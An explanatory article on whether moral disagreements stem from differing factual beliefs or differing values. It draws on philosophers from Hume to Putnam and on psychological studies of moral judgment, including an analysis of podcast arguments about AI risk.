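# Factual and Evaluative Sources of Moral Disagreement and Error

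## What does it mean for a moral disagreement to rest on facts or on values?

Moral disagreement is disagreement about what is right, wrong, permissible or required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and meat-eating as frequent examples. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty may disagree about facts, such as whether executions deter murderers or how often courts convict the innocent. They may also agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the state may kill someone as a punishment, which is a question of values. Philosophers have long separated these two sources of disagreement, and psychologists and political scientists have since tried to measure them.

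The source of a moral disagreement matters because it limits how much evidence can help resolve it. Suppose someone opposes the death penalty only because she thinks it deters nobody. If she is wrong, a good enough study of murder rates can correct her, and she may drop her opposition. If she opposes it because she thinks the state must never kill a prisoner, the same study gives her no reason to change her mind. So anyone who hopes that more research or better-informed advisers will improve people's moral judgments is assuming that many of the errors in those judgments come from factual mistakes.

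### Facts, values and verdicts

A *moral verdict* is a judgment that a particular act, practice or policy is right, wrong, permissible or required. A *factual belief* is a belief about how the world is, was or will be that contains no judgment about what is good or right. This includes beliefs about what causes what and about what others experience. A belief can be factual in this sense even if it is false or very hard to check. A *basic value* is a view about what matters, or how much, that its holder does not derive from another value together with factual beliefs. For example, someone who thinks suffering is bad, and has no further reason to give, holds a basic value. Most people who value money value it for what it buys, so for them it is not a basic value.

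No moral verdict follows from factual beliefs alone. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of this point in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume noticed that writers on morality would reason for a while about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then switch without warning to "ought" and "ought not". He pointed out that "ought" expresses a new relation, and said these writers should have explained how it could follow from statements of such a different kind.

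Hume also made a stronger claim about where morality comes from. He suggested that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but you will not find the vice until you look into yourself and notice a feeling of disapproval. Even someone who rejects this account and believes there are moral truths as objective as those of physics can accept his point about "ought", that a moral conclusion needs a moral premise.

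A value premise is easy to miss when everybody shares it. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik (2019) imagines a society whose people are healthier, better educated, richer, freer and more secure than those of another. We can conclude that the first society is better, at least in some respects, only if we assume that it is good for people to be healthy, educated and so on. Nobody bothers to state that assumption, so the conclusion seems to follow immediately from the facts. A dispute can therefore look purely factual just because the parties share the relevant value.

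### Belief and attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, drew the distinction that most later work starts from. Two people *disagree in belief* when one believes something, the other believes something incompatible with it, and neither is content to leave the other's belief unchallenged. Doctors who dispute the cause of an illness disagree in this way. Two people *disagree in attitude* when one favours a thing that the other disfavours, or favours less, and neither is content to leave it at that. Stevenson's example is a pair of men who plan to dine together and want different restaurants. Opposed beliefs cannot both be true, whereas opposed attitudes cannot both be satisfied. (A dispute about whether most voters will favour a tax is a disagreement in belief, even though attitudes are its subject.)

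Stevenson thought that moral arguments usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In his example, a union representative argues that workers ought to get higher wages, and a company representative argues that they ought not. They may disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen, how badly the workers are faring, or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. But on Stevenson's account, their disagreement in attitude determines which beliefs are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company observes that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will dismiss this because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. Once the company comes to favour the higher wage, the union will stop arguing about living costs, even if they still disagree about them. If the two sides agreed on every fact but still wanted different wages, neither would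 consider the matter closed.

Stevenson's claim about relevance is open to doubt. He made a fact's relevance depend on whether it is likely to change somebody's mind, but a fact might bear on whether a wage is just even if both negotiators were too stubborn to heed it. This objection does not undermine his description of how such arguments proceed.

An attitude in Stevenson's sense is not the same as a basic value, because attitudes often depend on beliefs. Stevenson gave the example of a child who stops wanting to touch a live coal on learning that it burns. Similarly, the union's support for higher pay comes largely from what it believes about rents and profits. To find the basic value, one has to ask what would be left of the attitude if the beliefs were different. Stevenson concluded that science can end a dispute about values only so far as agreement in belief happens to bring agreement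 in attitude. He thought it at least possible for two people to share every belief, make no error of logic and still differ because of temperament, early training or social position, but he declined to guess whether this ever happens. Philosophers call a disagreement that would survive such conditions *radical*.

### Five places to part company

"Facts or values" is too coarse a sorting for most real arguments. In a dispute like Stevenson's, the two sides can part on at least five kinds of premise:

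- **Present facts.** How much have food and rent gone up, and what did the company earn last year?
- **Forecasts.** Will the company still be profitable in two years if it pays more?
- **Causes.** Both sides may expect jobs to disappear, while one blames the higher wage and the other a slump that was coming anyway.
- **Definitions.** Does a "living wage" have to support one worker or a family?
- **Evaluations.** How much does the comfort of the workers count against the return to the owners? Is a freely made bargain fair however little it pays?

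Present facts, forecasts and causes are all matters of factual belief, but some are harder to settle with evidence than others. Last year's earnings can be checked in the accounts. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* that claims about the distant past, or about the effect of a policy on future generations, may be practically impossible to resolve. They add that the parties often distrust each other's sources, so that a dispute about a fact becomes a dispute about who is fit to report it.

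Some premises are hard to classify as factual or evaluative. An essay on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics gives the example of whether a foetus is a person. Two people might agree on everything in the embryology textbook and still answer differently. The question might be whether a foetus has a soul, which concerns how the world is, though no observation seems able to settle it. It might be what "person" means, which is a matter of definition, or whether the foetus has a claim to protection, which is already an evaluation. People who argue about it do not always know which question they are addressing.

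More generally, facts and values are hard to separate because words such as "harm" and "cruel" describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call the concepts behind such words *thick*. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (2004) observed that if he calls his child's teacher very cruel, he has criticised him both as a teacher and as a man, and need not add that he is not a good teacher. Yet a historian can write that the cruelties of a regime provoked rebellions simply to explain events. Putnam argued that one cannot in general split such a word into a neutral description and a separate expression of disapproval.

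The philosopher Philippa Foot thought that thick words could bridge Hume's gap between facts and values. If an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect, she argued, then it is rude, and to call it rude is to condemn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out a common reply using the word "lewd". By Foot's reasoning, anyone who accepts that something is an overt sexual display would have to infer that it is lewd, and so bad in a way. Yet many people accept the description and see nothing bad about the display, without contradicting themselves. This is a strong objection to the idea that the description alone commits anyone to the condemnation. It is a weaker argument that the display isn't lewd, since a word can be true of something even if people decline to use it.

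We can still sort disagreements into those about facts and those about values, and Putnam himself accepted that distinction as long as no one treats it as absolute. But we need to ask how people are using a word like "harm". Two parents who disagree about whether smacking harms children may disagree about whether it makes them more aggressive at fifteen. Or they may agree about that and about the pain, but disagree about whether brief pain that teaches a lesson counts as harm.

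### The counterfactual test

The obvious way to find out whether a moral disagreement rests on facts or values is the *counterfactual test*, which checks whether a person's verdict would change if their factual beliefs changed but their values didn't, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* reproduces an example in which Stevenson used this idea in another setting. An onlooker sees a chess expert open weakly against a novice and wonders whether the expert thinks the move is strong or merely wants to be kind. One can imagine the expert's beliefs staying fixed while the desire to win varies, or the desire staying fixed while the beliefs vary.

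An invented case shows how the test works and where it fails. A town is considering a lower speed limit, which everyone agrees would add 18,000 hours a year to drivers' travel time. Ann expects it to prevent 4 injuries a year and would give up 10,000 hours of drivers' time to prevent each one. To her the limit is worth 4 × 10,000 = 40,000 hours, so she supports it. Ben expects it to prevent 2 injuries a year and would give up 5,000 hours for each. To him it is worth 10,000 hours, so he opposes it. The table shows what the limit is worth, in hours, for each combination of forecast and value.

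| | Expects 4 injuries prevented | Expects 2 injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Would give up 10,000 hours per injury | 40,000 (Ann) | 20,000 |
| Would give up 5,000 hours per injury | 20,000 | 10,000 (Ben) |

If Ben adopted Ann's forecast but kept his own values, the limit would be worth 20,000 hours to him, more than the 18,000 hours lost, and he would support it. He would also support it if he adopted Ann's values but kept his own forecast, because the limit would again be worth 20,000 hours to him. Investigators could therefore report, without making a mistake, that the dispute was factual if they tested only the change in forecast, or evaluative if they tested only the change in values.

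Now suppose the limit takes 30,000 hours of people's time. Ann still supports it and Ben still opposes it, but changing only his forecast or only his values would no longer change his mind, because either change alone would justify giving up only 20,000 hours. He would support the limit only if both changed. The test's result has therefore gone from either change being sufficient to neither being sufficient, even though Ann's and Ben's actual forecasts and values are the same as before.

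It also matters whose mind changes. If the limit took up 18,000 hours, Ann would still support it after adopting just one of Ben's forecast or his values, because it would still be worth 20,000 hours to her. If it took up 30,000 hours, either change would turn her against it.

Measuring the gap between Ann and Ben instead of comparing their verdicts doesn't help either. They are 30,000 hours apart. If we change Ben's forecast first, the gap shrinks by 10,000 hours, which leaves 20,000 to his values. If we change his values first, they account for 10,000 hours and his forecast for 20,000. The factual share is a third or two thirds, depending on the order, because the forecast and the value are multiplied together. Averaging the two orders gives half, but that is a convention. So there may be no single answer to what share of this disagreement is factual, even for an investigator who knows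 everything about both people.

It is often more useful to ask whether people would still disagree if they knew the facts. A good traffic study would give both Ann and Ben the correct forecast, which may not be Ann's. If 18,000 hours are lost to the limit and the correct figure is 4, both will support the limit. If the correct figure is 2, Ann will still support it and Ben will still oppose it, and further study of that road's injuries won't resolve their disagreement. They can't know before the study whether it will lead them to agree.

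### How deep does a value go?

Ann's figure of 10,000 hours, which the example treated as a basic value, may rest partly on a belief about injuries. She may be picturing injuries that leave people unable to walk. If she learned that most injuries on that road are sprained wrists, she might lower her figure to 3,000.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in a 1967 essay that Putnam discusses at length, called a value judgment basic for a person if no conceivable change in factual assumptions would make the person revise it. Someone might hold that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. If he would waver on supposing that the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer, his judgment is not basic. Sen thought that everybody holds many nonbasic judgments, since a person with only basic ones would not need to know any facts to answer the moral questions he could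 answer.

A single imagined change of fact can be enough for the test to show that a judgment is not basic, but the test cannot show that a judgment is basic, because nobody has considered every conceivable change. Sen used this point against the economist Lionel Robbins, who had written that where people disagree about ends "it is a case of thy blood or mine", and that if they disagree about the morality of charging interest there is no room for argument. Sen asked how Robbins could know that their views about interest were basic.

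People's own reports also may not reliably show whether their disagreement rests on facts or values. The Practical Ethics essay suggests that some people who call cloning intrinsically wrong are really worried about its effects, and appeal to principle because the effects are so hard to establish. Its evidence is that fierce opposition to new technologies often fades when the feared results fail to appear. This is consistent with the suggestion, but the essay acknowledges that opposition may also fade because people get used to the technology.

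### Disagreement is not error

A *moral error* is a mistaken moral verdict, whether it comes from a false factual belief, a mistaken value, bad reasoning or bias. Counting disagreements is a poor way of counting errors, because people can agree on a mistaken verdict. Suppose Ann and Ben both expect the limit to prevent 4 injuries and use up 18,000 hours, and both support it. If it would in fact prevent only 1 injury, that benefit is worth 10,000 hours by Ann's values and 5,000 by Ben's, so both are wrong by their own values. A whole society can agree in error in the same way. A false belief may also leave a verdict unchanged. If the limit would prevent 3 injuries, Ann's forecast is wrong, but her support for the limit is still correct by her values.

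People can be in error without being wicked. Hume imagined a man who sees a fruit from a distance, wrongly takes it for delicious, and then chooses the wrong means of reaching it. Nobody would think worse of his character for either mistake. Hume distinguished such mistakes of fact from a "mistake of right", which presupposes that a real right and wrong already exist.

Philosophers disagree about whether there is one, and so about what a mistaken *value* could be. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If Jane judges meat-eating wrong and Eric denies it, one of them has a false belief, just as if they disagreed about the age of the Earth, and a basic value can be false in the same way. Relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim varies with the standards of a person or a society. Jane can then misjudge what her own standards imply, but no further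 standard shows hers to be false. Jane and Eric may both be right, which critics find absurd, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some relativists reply that the two still have conflicting attitudes. Expressivists, who build on Stevenson's work, think a moral judgment expresses an attitude rather than describing a fact. An expressivist can call Eric's value mistaken, but she is then expressing her own opposition to it, not reporting a discovery. All three can say that Ann makes a mistake when a false forecast leads her to support a limit that her own values would have her reject.

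## How much present-day moral disagreement goes with different factual beliefs?

Nobody has measured the factual share of moral disagreement as a whole, and the speed-limit example suggests that there may be no single figure. Psychologists have instead tried smaller versions of the counterfactual test. Some ask people to suppose that a fact is different and see whether their moral verdict changes. Others survey large samples about their factual beliefs and moral verdicts and see which are correlated. More recently, researchers have used language models to break public arguments into premises and sort the premises by type.

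### Changing the facts in an imagined case

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues use the term *informational assumptions* for the factual beliefs on which a moral judgment depends. In *Judging social issues* (1991), Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb asked adolescents and young adults about abortion, homosexuality and pornography. Participants disagreed far more about these issues than about killing or rape, and those on opposite sides tended to hold different assumptions. Those who condemned abortion, for example, tended to think that the foetus was already a human life.

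In a separate study the same year, Cecilia Wainryb asked participants to judge an act, such as a father spanking his child, and then to judge it again supposing the facts were different. Their judgments tended to change with the supposed facts. Someone might accept the spanking because it teaches the child to behave, but condemn it when asked to suppose that it teaches nothing. That person and an opponent of spanking may both believe that it is wrong to hurt a child for no benefit.

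Wainryb's method, like the similar counterfactual test, can show that a belief matters to a verdict, but not how much the verdict depends on other things. Asking someone to suppose that spanking teaches nothing also comes close to telling them which answer would be consistent. And a person who says she would change her verdict if the facts were different may still reject every study that reports such facts.

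Robinson, Funk and colleagues (2005), in *Changing Beliefs About Corporal Punishment*, gave people real information instead of a supposition. They measured trainee teachers' beliefs about corporal punishment before and after they read research on its effectiveness and side effects. The trainees who changed their minds about using it on their own children had also learned more about its ineffectiveness. This fits Wainryb's result, though trainees who were already wavering may have read the research with a more open mind.

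### Who is vulnerable to harm?

Two theories give opposite answers on whether political disagreement comes mainly from different factual beliefs or different values. Moral foundations theory, which the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with others, traces moral judgments to at least five kinds of intuition. *Spanning our differences*, an article on moral psychology in medicine, lists them as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. On this theory, people disagree mainly because they weigh these concerns differently. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* cites research in this tradition suggesting that liberals give more weight than conservatives to care and fairness, while conservatives give more to loyalty, authority and purity.

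The theory of dyadic morality holds that everyone judges acts by harm, and that an act seems immoral when we see an agent intentionally hurting a victim. If so, people who disagree about an act may simply see different victims.

Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in twelve studies, reported in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*. They compared people's "assumptions of vulnerability", meaning their beliefs about who or what is especially susceptible to harm, mistreatment and victimisation. More than 6,000 people took part, according to *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views* (Manne, 2026).

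*New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 400 people rated how immoral six acts were, such as students burning an American flag or the detention of illegal immigrants at the border, and how vulnerable the target of each act was. Their vulnerability ratings predicted their immorality ratings better than their politics alone did.

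In another study, 932 people rated the vulnerability of four types of target: the environment, marginalised people, the powerful (such as police officers) and the divine. Liberals rated the environment and marginalised people as more vulnerable than conservatives did, while conservatives gave higher ratings to the powerful and the divine. The same pattern appeared among 1,832 religious Americans. It also appeared among 403 people who read only abstract definitions of the four types, so reactions to words like "immigrants" or "police" do not fully explain it.

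People on the far left and the far right nevertheless both rated transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. The far left saw a larger gap, rating chief executives as almost invulnerable, while the far right rated the groups more similarly. Manne's statement that conservatives view all these groups as equally vulnerable is therefore too strong.

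To compare the two theories, Womick and colleagues asked 484 people for their stances on eight political issues and measured their assumptions of vulnerability and their moral foundations. The vulnerability ratings helped predict people's stances even after the researchers controlled for the foundations. On issues involving the environment and marginalised people, the ratings predicted stances much better than the foundations did.

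This result is less decisive than it sounds. A question about how vulnerable immigrants are is much closer to the immigration debate than a general question about loyalty or care, so we would expect it to predict people's stances better whichever theory is right. A high score on loyalty also doesn't show that loyalty is one of someone's basic values, since she may value it only because she believes that groups fall apart without it.

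Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of Womick's co-authors, told Manne that the disagreement stems from different assumptions about who is vulnerable "rather than fundamentally different moral values". But "vulnerable to mistreatment" is only partly a factual description, so people can disagree about who is vulnerable because their values differ. We can count how often immigrants and police officers suffer assaults, but *mistreatment* is a thick word, like "cruel". Suppose two people agree that a chief executive will face a higher tax bill, a hostile press and a crowd outside his house. If one calls this mistreatment and the other calls it accountability, they could give him different vulnerability scores while agreeing about everything that will happen to him.

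The flag is a harder case because it cannot feel anything. Someone who rates a flag as highly vulnerable may mean that it burns easily, that burning it hurts people who love it, or just that nobody should burn it. In the last case, the rating repeats the person's moral verdict, so we can't learn from the correlation between them where the verdict came from. Ratings of the divine have the same problem, and they also depend on whether a person believes in a God who can be wronged.

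In other studies in the set, the ratings were highly stable when 920 people gave them twice, a week apart. Among 186 people who chose between pairs of real charities, the ratings predicted which charities received the money. These results show that the ratings reflect real attitudes, but a stable attitude that guides someone's donations could be either a belief or a value.

Womick and colleagues also ran an experiment with 506 people to test whether thinking about vulnerability changes verdicts. Everyone read about a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Those who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged his refusal less harshly, and those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more harshly. So attention to someone's vulnerability can change a verdict, but it need not do so by changing a factual belief. Writing about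 how the executive might get hurt may arouse sympathy for him and lead people to give his interests more weight.

All of this evidence comes from mostly white samples in the United States. Researchers could separate factual beliefs from values more cleanly by asking participants for checkable predictions, such as how many police officers in a thousand will be injured at work this year, and then asking how bad each injury would be.

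Experiments with moral dilemmas give some evidence that liberals and conservatives also weigh the same harms differently. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews a method that separately measures people's sensitivity to an act's consequences and to moral norms. In three studies, two with American participants and one with British, liberals were more sensitive to consequences than conservatives but equally sensitive to norms. Both groups read the same descriptions of the dilemmas, which suggests a difference in values, unless some participants didn't believe what they read.

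### Wrongs without victims

The central problem in experiments on "harmless wrongs" is whether participants believe the story they read. If everyone judges by harm, nobody should condemn an act that they think harms no one. Turiel defined moral transgressions as those involving harm, injustice or the violation of rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Haidt and the anthropologist Richard Shweder objected that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral wrongs.

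In 1993 Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias published a study of 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States. The participants heard stories about offensive acts with no apparent victim, such as a woman cleaning her toilet with an old flag. Students at elite universities mostly thought such acts were matters of convention or personal taste. Most other participants, especially poorer ones, thought the acts were morally wrong. How much an act bothered people predicted their verdicts better than how harmful they thought it was.

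Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy later studied students' reactions to a story about a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, who decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the sex, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students condemned the act. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, an interviewer reminded them that the story had ruled these out. Many gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, a reaction that Haidt called *moral dumbfounding*. If these students really accepted that nobody was hurt, more facts about harm could not settle their disagreement with someone who saw nothing wrong.

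Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this in 2015. In three studies, they found that people tended not to believe the siblings' act was harmless. Someone who thinks Julie may come to regret it has a good reason to condemn it, even if an interviewer insists that she won't. Once the researchers took account of such doubts and of participants' other reasons, they found hardly any dumbfounding. A person could also accept the happy ending and still think the siblings took a reckless risk, since they could not have known beforehand that all would go well.

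These doubts make moral dumbfounding much weaker evidence that people disagree about values alone. But they don't show that the disagreement is factual, because thinking an act wrong may itself lead people to doubt that it is harmless. Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward (2014) found something like this in five studies. Their participants saw victims in supposedly harmless wrongs even when they had to answer quickly, which suggests that they weren't inventing the harm later to defend themselves. The researchers took this as support for dyadic morality, but on their account, sensing that an act is wrong leads people to see a victim. If the same thing happens in the vulnerability studies, which Gray co-authored, some people will rate the flag as vulnerable because they object to burning it.

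### Taking public arguments apart

Another approach is to look at the reasons people give outside experiments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses interviews from April 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American programme on which scientists, executives and writers often discuss artificial intelligence.

Language models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. They then extracted each guest's conclusions and supporting premises, and sorted the premises into the same five kinds that can divide the two sides of Stevenson's wage dispute. At each stage, DeepSeek and Claude worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. This gave 1,943 conclusions.

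People often don't state premises they take to be obvious, so the models also supplied the unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed to make sense. About 43% of the evaluative premises were implicit, compared with 9% of the factual ones, so counting only explicit statements would have missed many of the values.

The researchers then chose three topics: the risk that AI destroys humanity, its effect on jobs, and its effect on human relationships, including the use of chatbots as companions. Within each topic they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. They used the models to check whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions and, if not, to find the premises that clashed. They called a clash a *root* if it did not depend on any other clash.

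The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards along the way. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep modifying themselves, and thinks an existential failure would leave no second chance. The models found seven clashes between the two men's arguments, four of which depended on their different forecasts of how AI will develop. Another source of disagreement was whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones in time. The two also disagreed about whether humanity's past success in finding countermeasures to new technologies is relevant to a danger of this kind.

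The table shows the average share of each type of root among the pairs in which the models found a clash.

| Type of root | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present or past fact | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

The first three rows, all factual beliefs, together account for about 85% of the roots on existential risk, 93% on jobs and 60% on companionship.

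The guests often mentioned present facts but rarely clashed over them. In the arguments about existential risk, such facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the roots. Values were also less contested than one would expect from how often they came up, as evaluations made up 16.6% of the premises and 11.1% of the roots.

In the debate on companionship, Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements. He thought real human interaction was preferable, so better scores from an artificial partner might not amount to the good that people want from a relationship. The models traced all the clashes between them to evaluations. But this debate was small, with 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Evaluations made up 33.4% of all its clashes, including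 those that were not roots, compared with 25.6% of its premises, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

These percentages do not measure what share of *moral* disagreement is factual. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can keep a superintelligent AI under control forever, which is a claim about what is possible, not about what anyone should do. When two people disagree about a conclusion like that, we would expect most of the premises they dispute to be factual too. Almost everyone also agrees that human extinction would be terrible, so there is less room for disagreement about values on this topic than on euthanasia, for example.

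Some of the arguments about jobs come closer to a moral verdict. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman thinks this will lead to a richer society and is no cause for concern, while Dalio wants governments to treat it as an emergency. The models identified two causal roots of the disagreement: whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the damage will correct itself. They also identified two evaluative roots, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of those it hurts. To tell how much of the dispute is factual, one would need to know, as with Ann and Ben, which changes in belief or value would alter either man's verdict. The even split between causal and evaluative roots does not show that the dispute is half factual.

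The models' work also needs checking. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the arguments extracted from summaries and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not review the later and harder judgment about which clashes were roots.

Koçak and colleagues argue that they haven't simply missed values that speakers left unstated. They cite a separate project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk debated one another for months, and which also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs. Yet the experts moved only a little closer together. Factual disagreements can persist through long debate, at least until the predicted events happen.

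The podcast study is better evidence about the arguments that listeners hear than about what the public thinks or what persuaded the guests. The guests have enough expertise or prominence for a long interview, and many know the same research, which may be why they seldom argue about present facts. Members of the public may disagree about those facts far more, or have no worked-out argument at all. The reasons a guest gives on air may also not be the ones that persuaded him. A listener choosing between LeCun and Yampolskiy needs to know how AI will develop much more than she needs to examine her values.

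### Why disputes about values look harder to resolve

Whether a dispute is factual or evaluative also affects how onlookers see it. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023), in *Decoding cultural conflicts*, ran two experiments using short descriptions of disagreements. They illustrate the distinction with a company considering an on-site daycare centre. Colleagues may disagree about whether the centre would make life easier for parents, which is a causal question. Or they may agree that it would, but disagree about whether helping parents is inclusive or unfair to employees without children.

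In the first experiment, participants could tell disagreements about what is desirable from disagreements about causes. In the second, either kind led observers to expect more personal conflict, bad feeling and avoidance, and to think a resolution less likely. These effects were stronger for disagreements about what is desirable than for those about causes, and strongest when the disagreement was about both.

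One explanation comes from earlier research on moral conviction, which found that people tend to think their moral beliefs apply to everyone but accept that tastes and customs vary. They are also less tolerant of people who disagree with them about something they see as moral, and more inclined to avoid them. People who disagree about whether daycare helps parents can suppose that somebody is misinformed, but when they disagree about fairness, each side may conclude that the other doesn't care about the right things.

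The experiments measured what observers expected, not whether real disputes about values last longer. They also used "moral" broadly, counting a preference for profit as a moral view. But the expectation may still matter, because people who wrongly assume that their opponents have different values may never ask what those opponents believe about the facts.

### Which came first?

Suppose a perfect survey found that everyone who condemns an act believes it does harm, and everyone who permits it believes it doesn't. This would not show that beliefs about harm explain the verdicts. People may have reached their verdicts first and adopted beliefs to match. Or another influence, such as a church or a political party, may have taught them both the belief and the verdict.

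In the abortion debate, it is hard to tell whether different factual beliefs cause the moral disagreement or result from it. An article from Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes diversity of opinion in universities, reports that large majorities of both pro-choice and pro-life Americans agree that a human should be protected once its life begins, and that the right to life matters more than the right to liberty. They disagree about when life begins. This could be a factual dispute between people with the same values, in which one side has less information about biology. But the article acknowledges that people's answers about when life begins could also be a by-product of their attitudes to abortion. Someone who supports abortion rights may be reluctant to describe the foetus as a human being because her own principles would then require protecting it.

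The experiments described above do not fully settle this. Wainryb's results show that a verdict can depend on a factual belief, but not how participants came to hold that belief. The experiment with the executive and the homeless person shows that a change in attention can alter a verdict, while Gray, Schein and Ward's results suggest that people who already think an act is wrong are quick to see harm in it. Factual beliefs and verdicts could also influence each other in the same person. For example, someone who comes to oppose spanking because of a study may then more readily believe the next study against it.

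To tell whether a factual belief led to a moral verdict or the verdict led to the belief, researchers have to follow people over time, or change the belief and see whether the verdict changes too. For example, two parents may both say in a survey that spanking does lasting damage and that it is wrong. One might have opposed spanking since childhood and believed the research because it supported his view. The other might have spanked her first child and stopped after reading the research. If better studies showed that spanking did no lasting damage, only she would have a reason to reconsider whether it is wrong.

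## Do people's values shape what they take the facts to be?

People with different values can come to hold different factual beliefs if they adjust what they expect from an act to fit their view of whether it is right. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, give an example from Nebraska, where legislators abolished the death penalty in May 2015 over the governor's veto. Supporters of abolition argued that executions were immoral and did not deter crime. The governor, Pete Ricketts, held that they were consistent with Catholic teaching and kept the public safe. People seldom take mixed positions, such as that executions save lives but are wrong, or that they deter nobody but murderers deserve them, though these are just as coherent.

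### Expecting little good from a bad act

To measure how closely moral and factual beliefs go together, the psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto asked more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms (*What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto, 2013). They first asked how right or wrong each practice was in itself, for instance whether the death penalty is wrong even if it prevents violent crime. They then asked about harms and benefits, such as whether executions deter criminals and how likely courts are to convict the innocent. On all four issues, the more inherently wrong people found a practice, the less benefit and the more harm they expected from it.

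The same thing happened with an imaginary case in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. People who thought it wrong to push him also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would suffer more pain. Because the case was made up, different sources of information can hardly explain the difference.

Perhaps these people were judging acts by their results. Someone who believes that executions deter nobody and sometimes kill the innocent may condemn executions for that reason, and may be unable to set those beliefs aside when asked to in a survey. Her factual beliefs would then explain her moral judgment, as they did for many of Wainryb's participants.

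Liu and Ditto ran an experiment to rule this out. They measured people's moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment before and after each person read one of two essays, one arguing that the death penalty is inherently moral and the other that it is inherently immoral. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other consequence of the death penalty. The essays changed readers' moral views in the intended direction, and their factual beliefs moved too. People who came to see executions as more immoral also came to think that executions prevented less crime and were more likely to kill innocent people. Those who read the opposite essay moved the other way.

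This is good evidence that a moral argument can change a factual belief without supplying any facts. It is less clear that the readers adjusted their factual beliefs to fit their values. An eloquent essay against executions may lead a reader to trust opponents of the death penalty more, and so to believe what she remembers them saying about deterrence. Or she may think that wrong acts usually turn out badly, and so expect bad results from executions because she thinks they are wrong. That would be a poor way to estimate murder rates, but she could reason like this without wanting executions to fail.

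Some people may not think it is a mistake to let their values influence their factual beliefs. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo describe three studies of everyday situations, such as deciding whether a friend has committed a crime. Participants treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence did not support. Someone who thinks she owes it to her friend to believe he is innocent won't be embarrassed to learn that loyalty influenced her belief.

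### Thinking about values first

*Motivated political reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2025) reports an experiment on whether merely thinking about their values affects what people take the facts to be. Unlike Liu and Ditto, who changed people's moral views, the three economists left people's values alone. They ran the experiment in January 2020 with a nationally representative American sample. It had 1,500 people in its four main groups, and another 363 who mostly served as an audience for one of those groups. The economists preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and plans before collecting the data.

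They paired a moral statement with a factual one on each of six topics: migration, animal welfare, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. On animal welfare, the moral statement was that eating animals is wrong, and the factual one was that animals feel less pain than humans. They chose factual statements on which scientists have no clear consensus. One group of 375 people rated only how likely the factual statements were to be true. Another group of 385 first said how far they agreed with the moral statements, then rated the factual ones.

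People who stated their values first held almost the same factual beliefs, on average, as people who answered only the factual questions. But the gap between left and right was 0.47 points on a five-point scale among those who stated their values first, compared with 0.27 among the others. Stating values first moved the left slightly towards the factual claims that support its positions and the right somewhat further away from them, so the two shifts nearly cancelled out in the average.

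Barron and colleagues had predicted that the gap would widen, though they had not specified in advance the regression that showed it. The result also held when they sorted people by party or by their 2016 vote, which the survey company had recorded separately. They had also predicted a larger effect on more divisive topics and did not find one, but with six topics they had little chance of detecting it.

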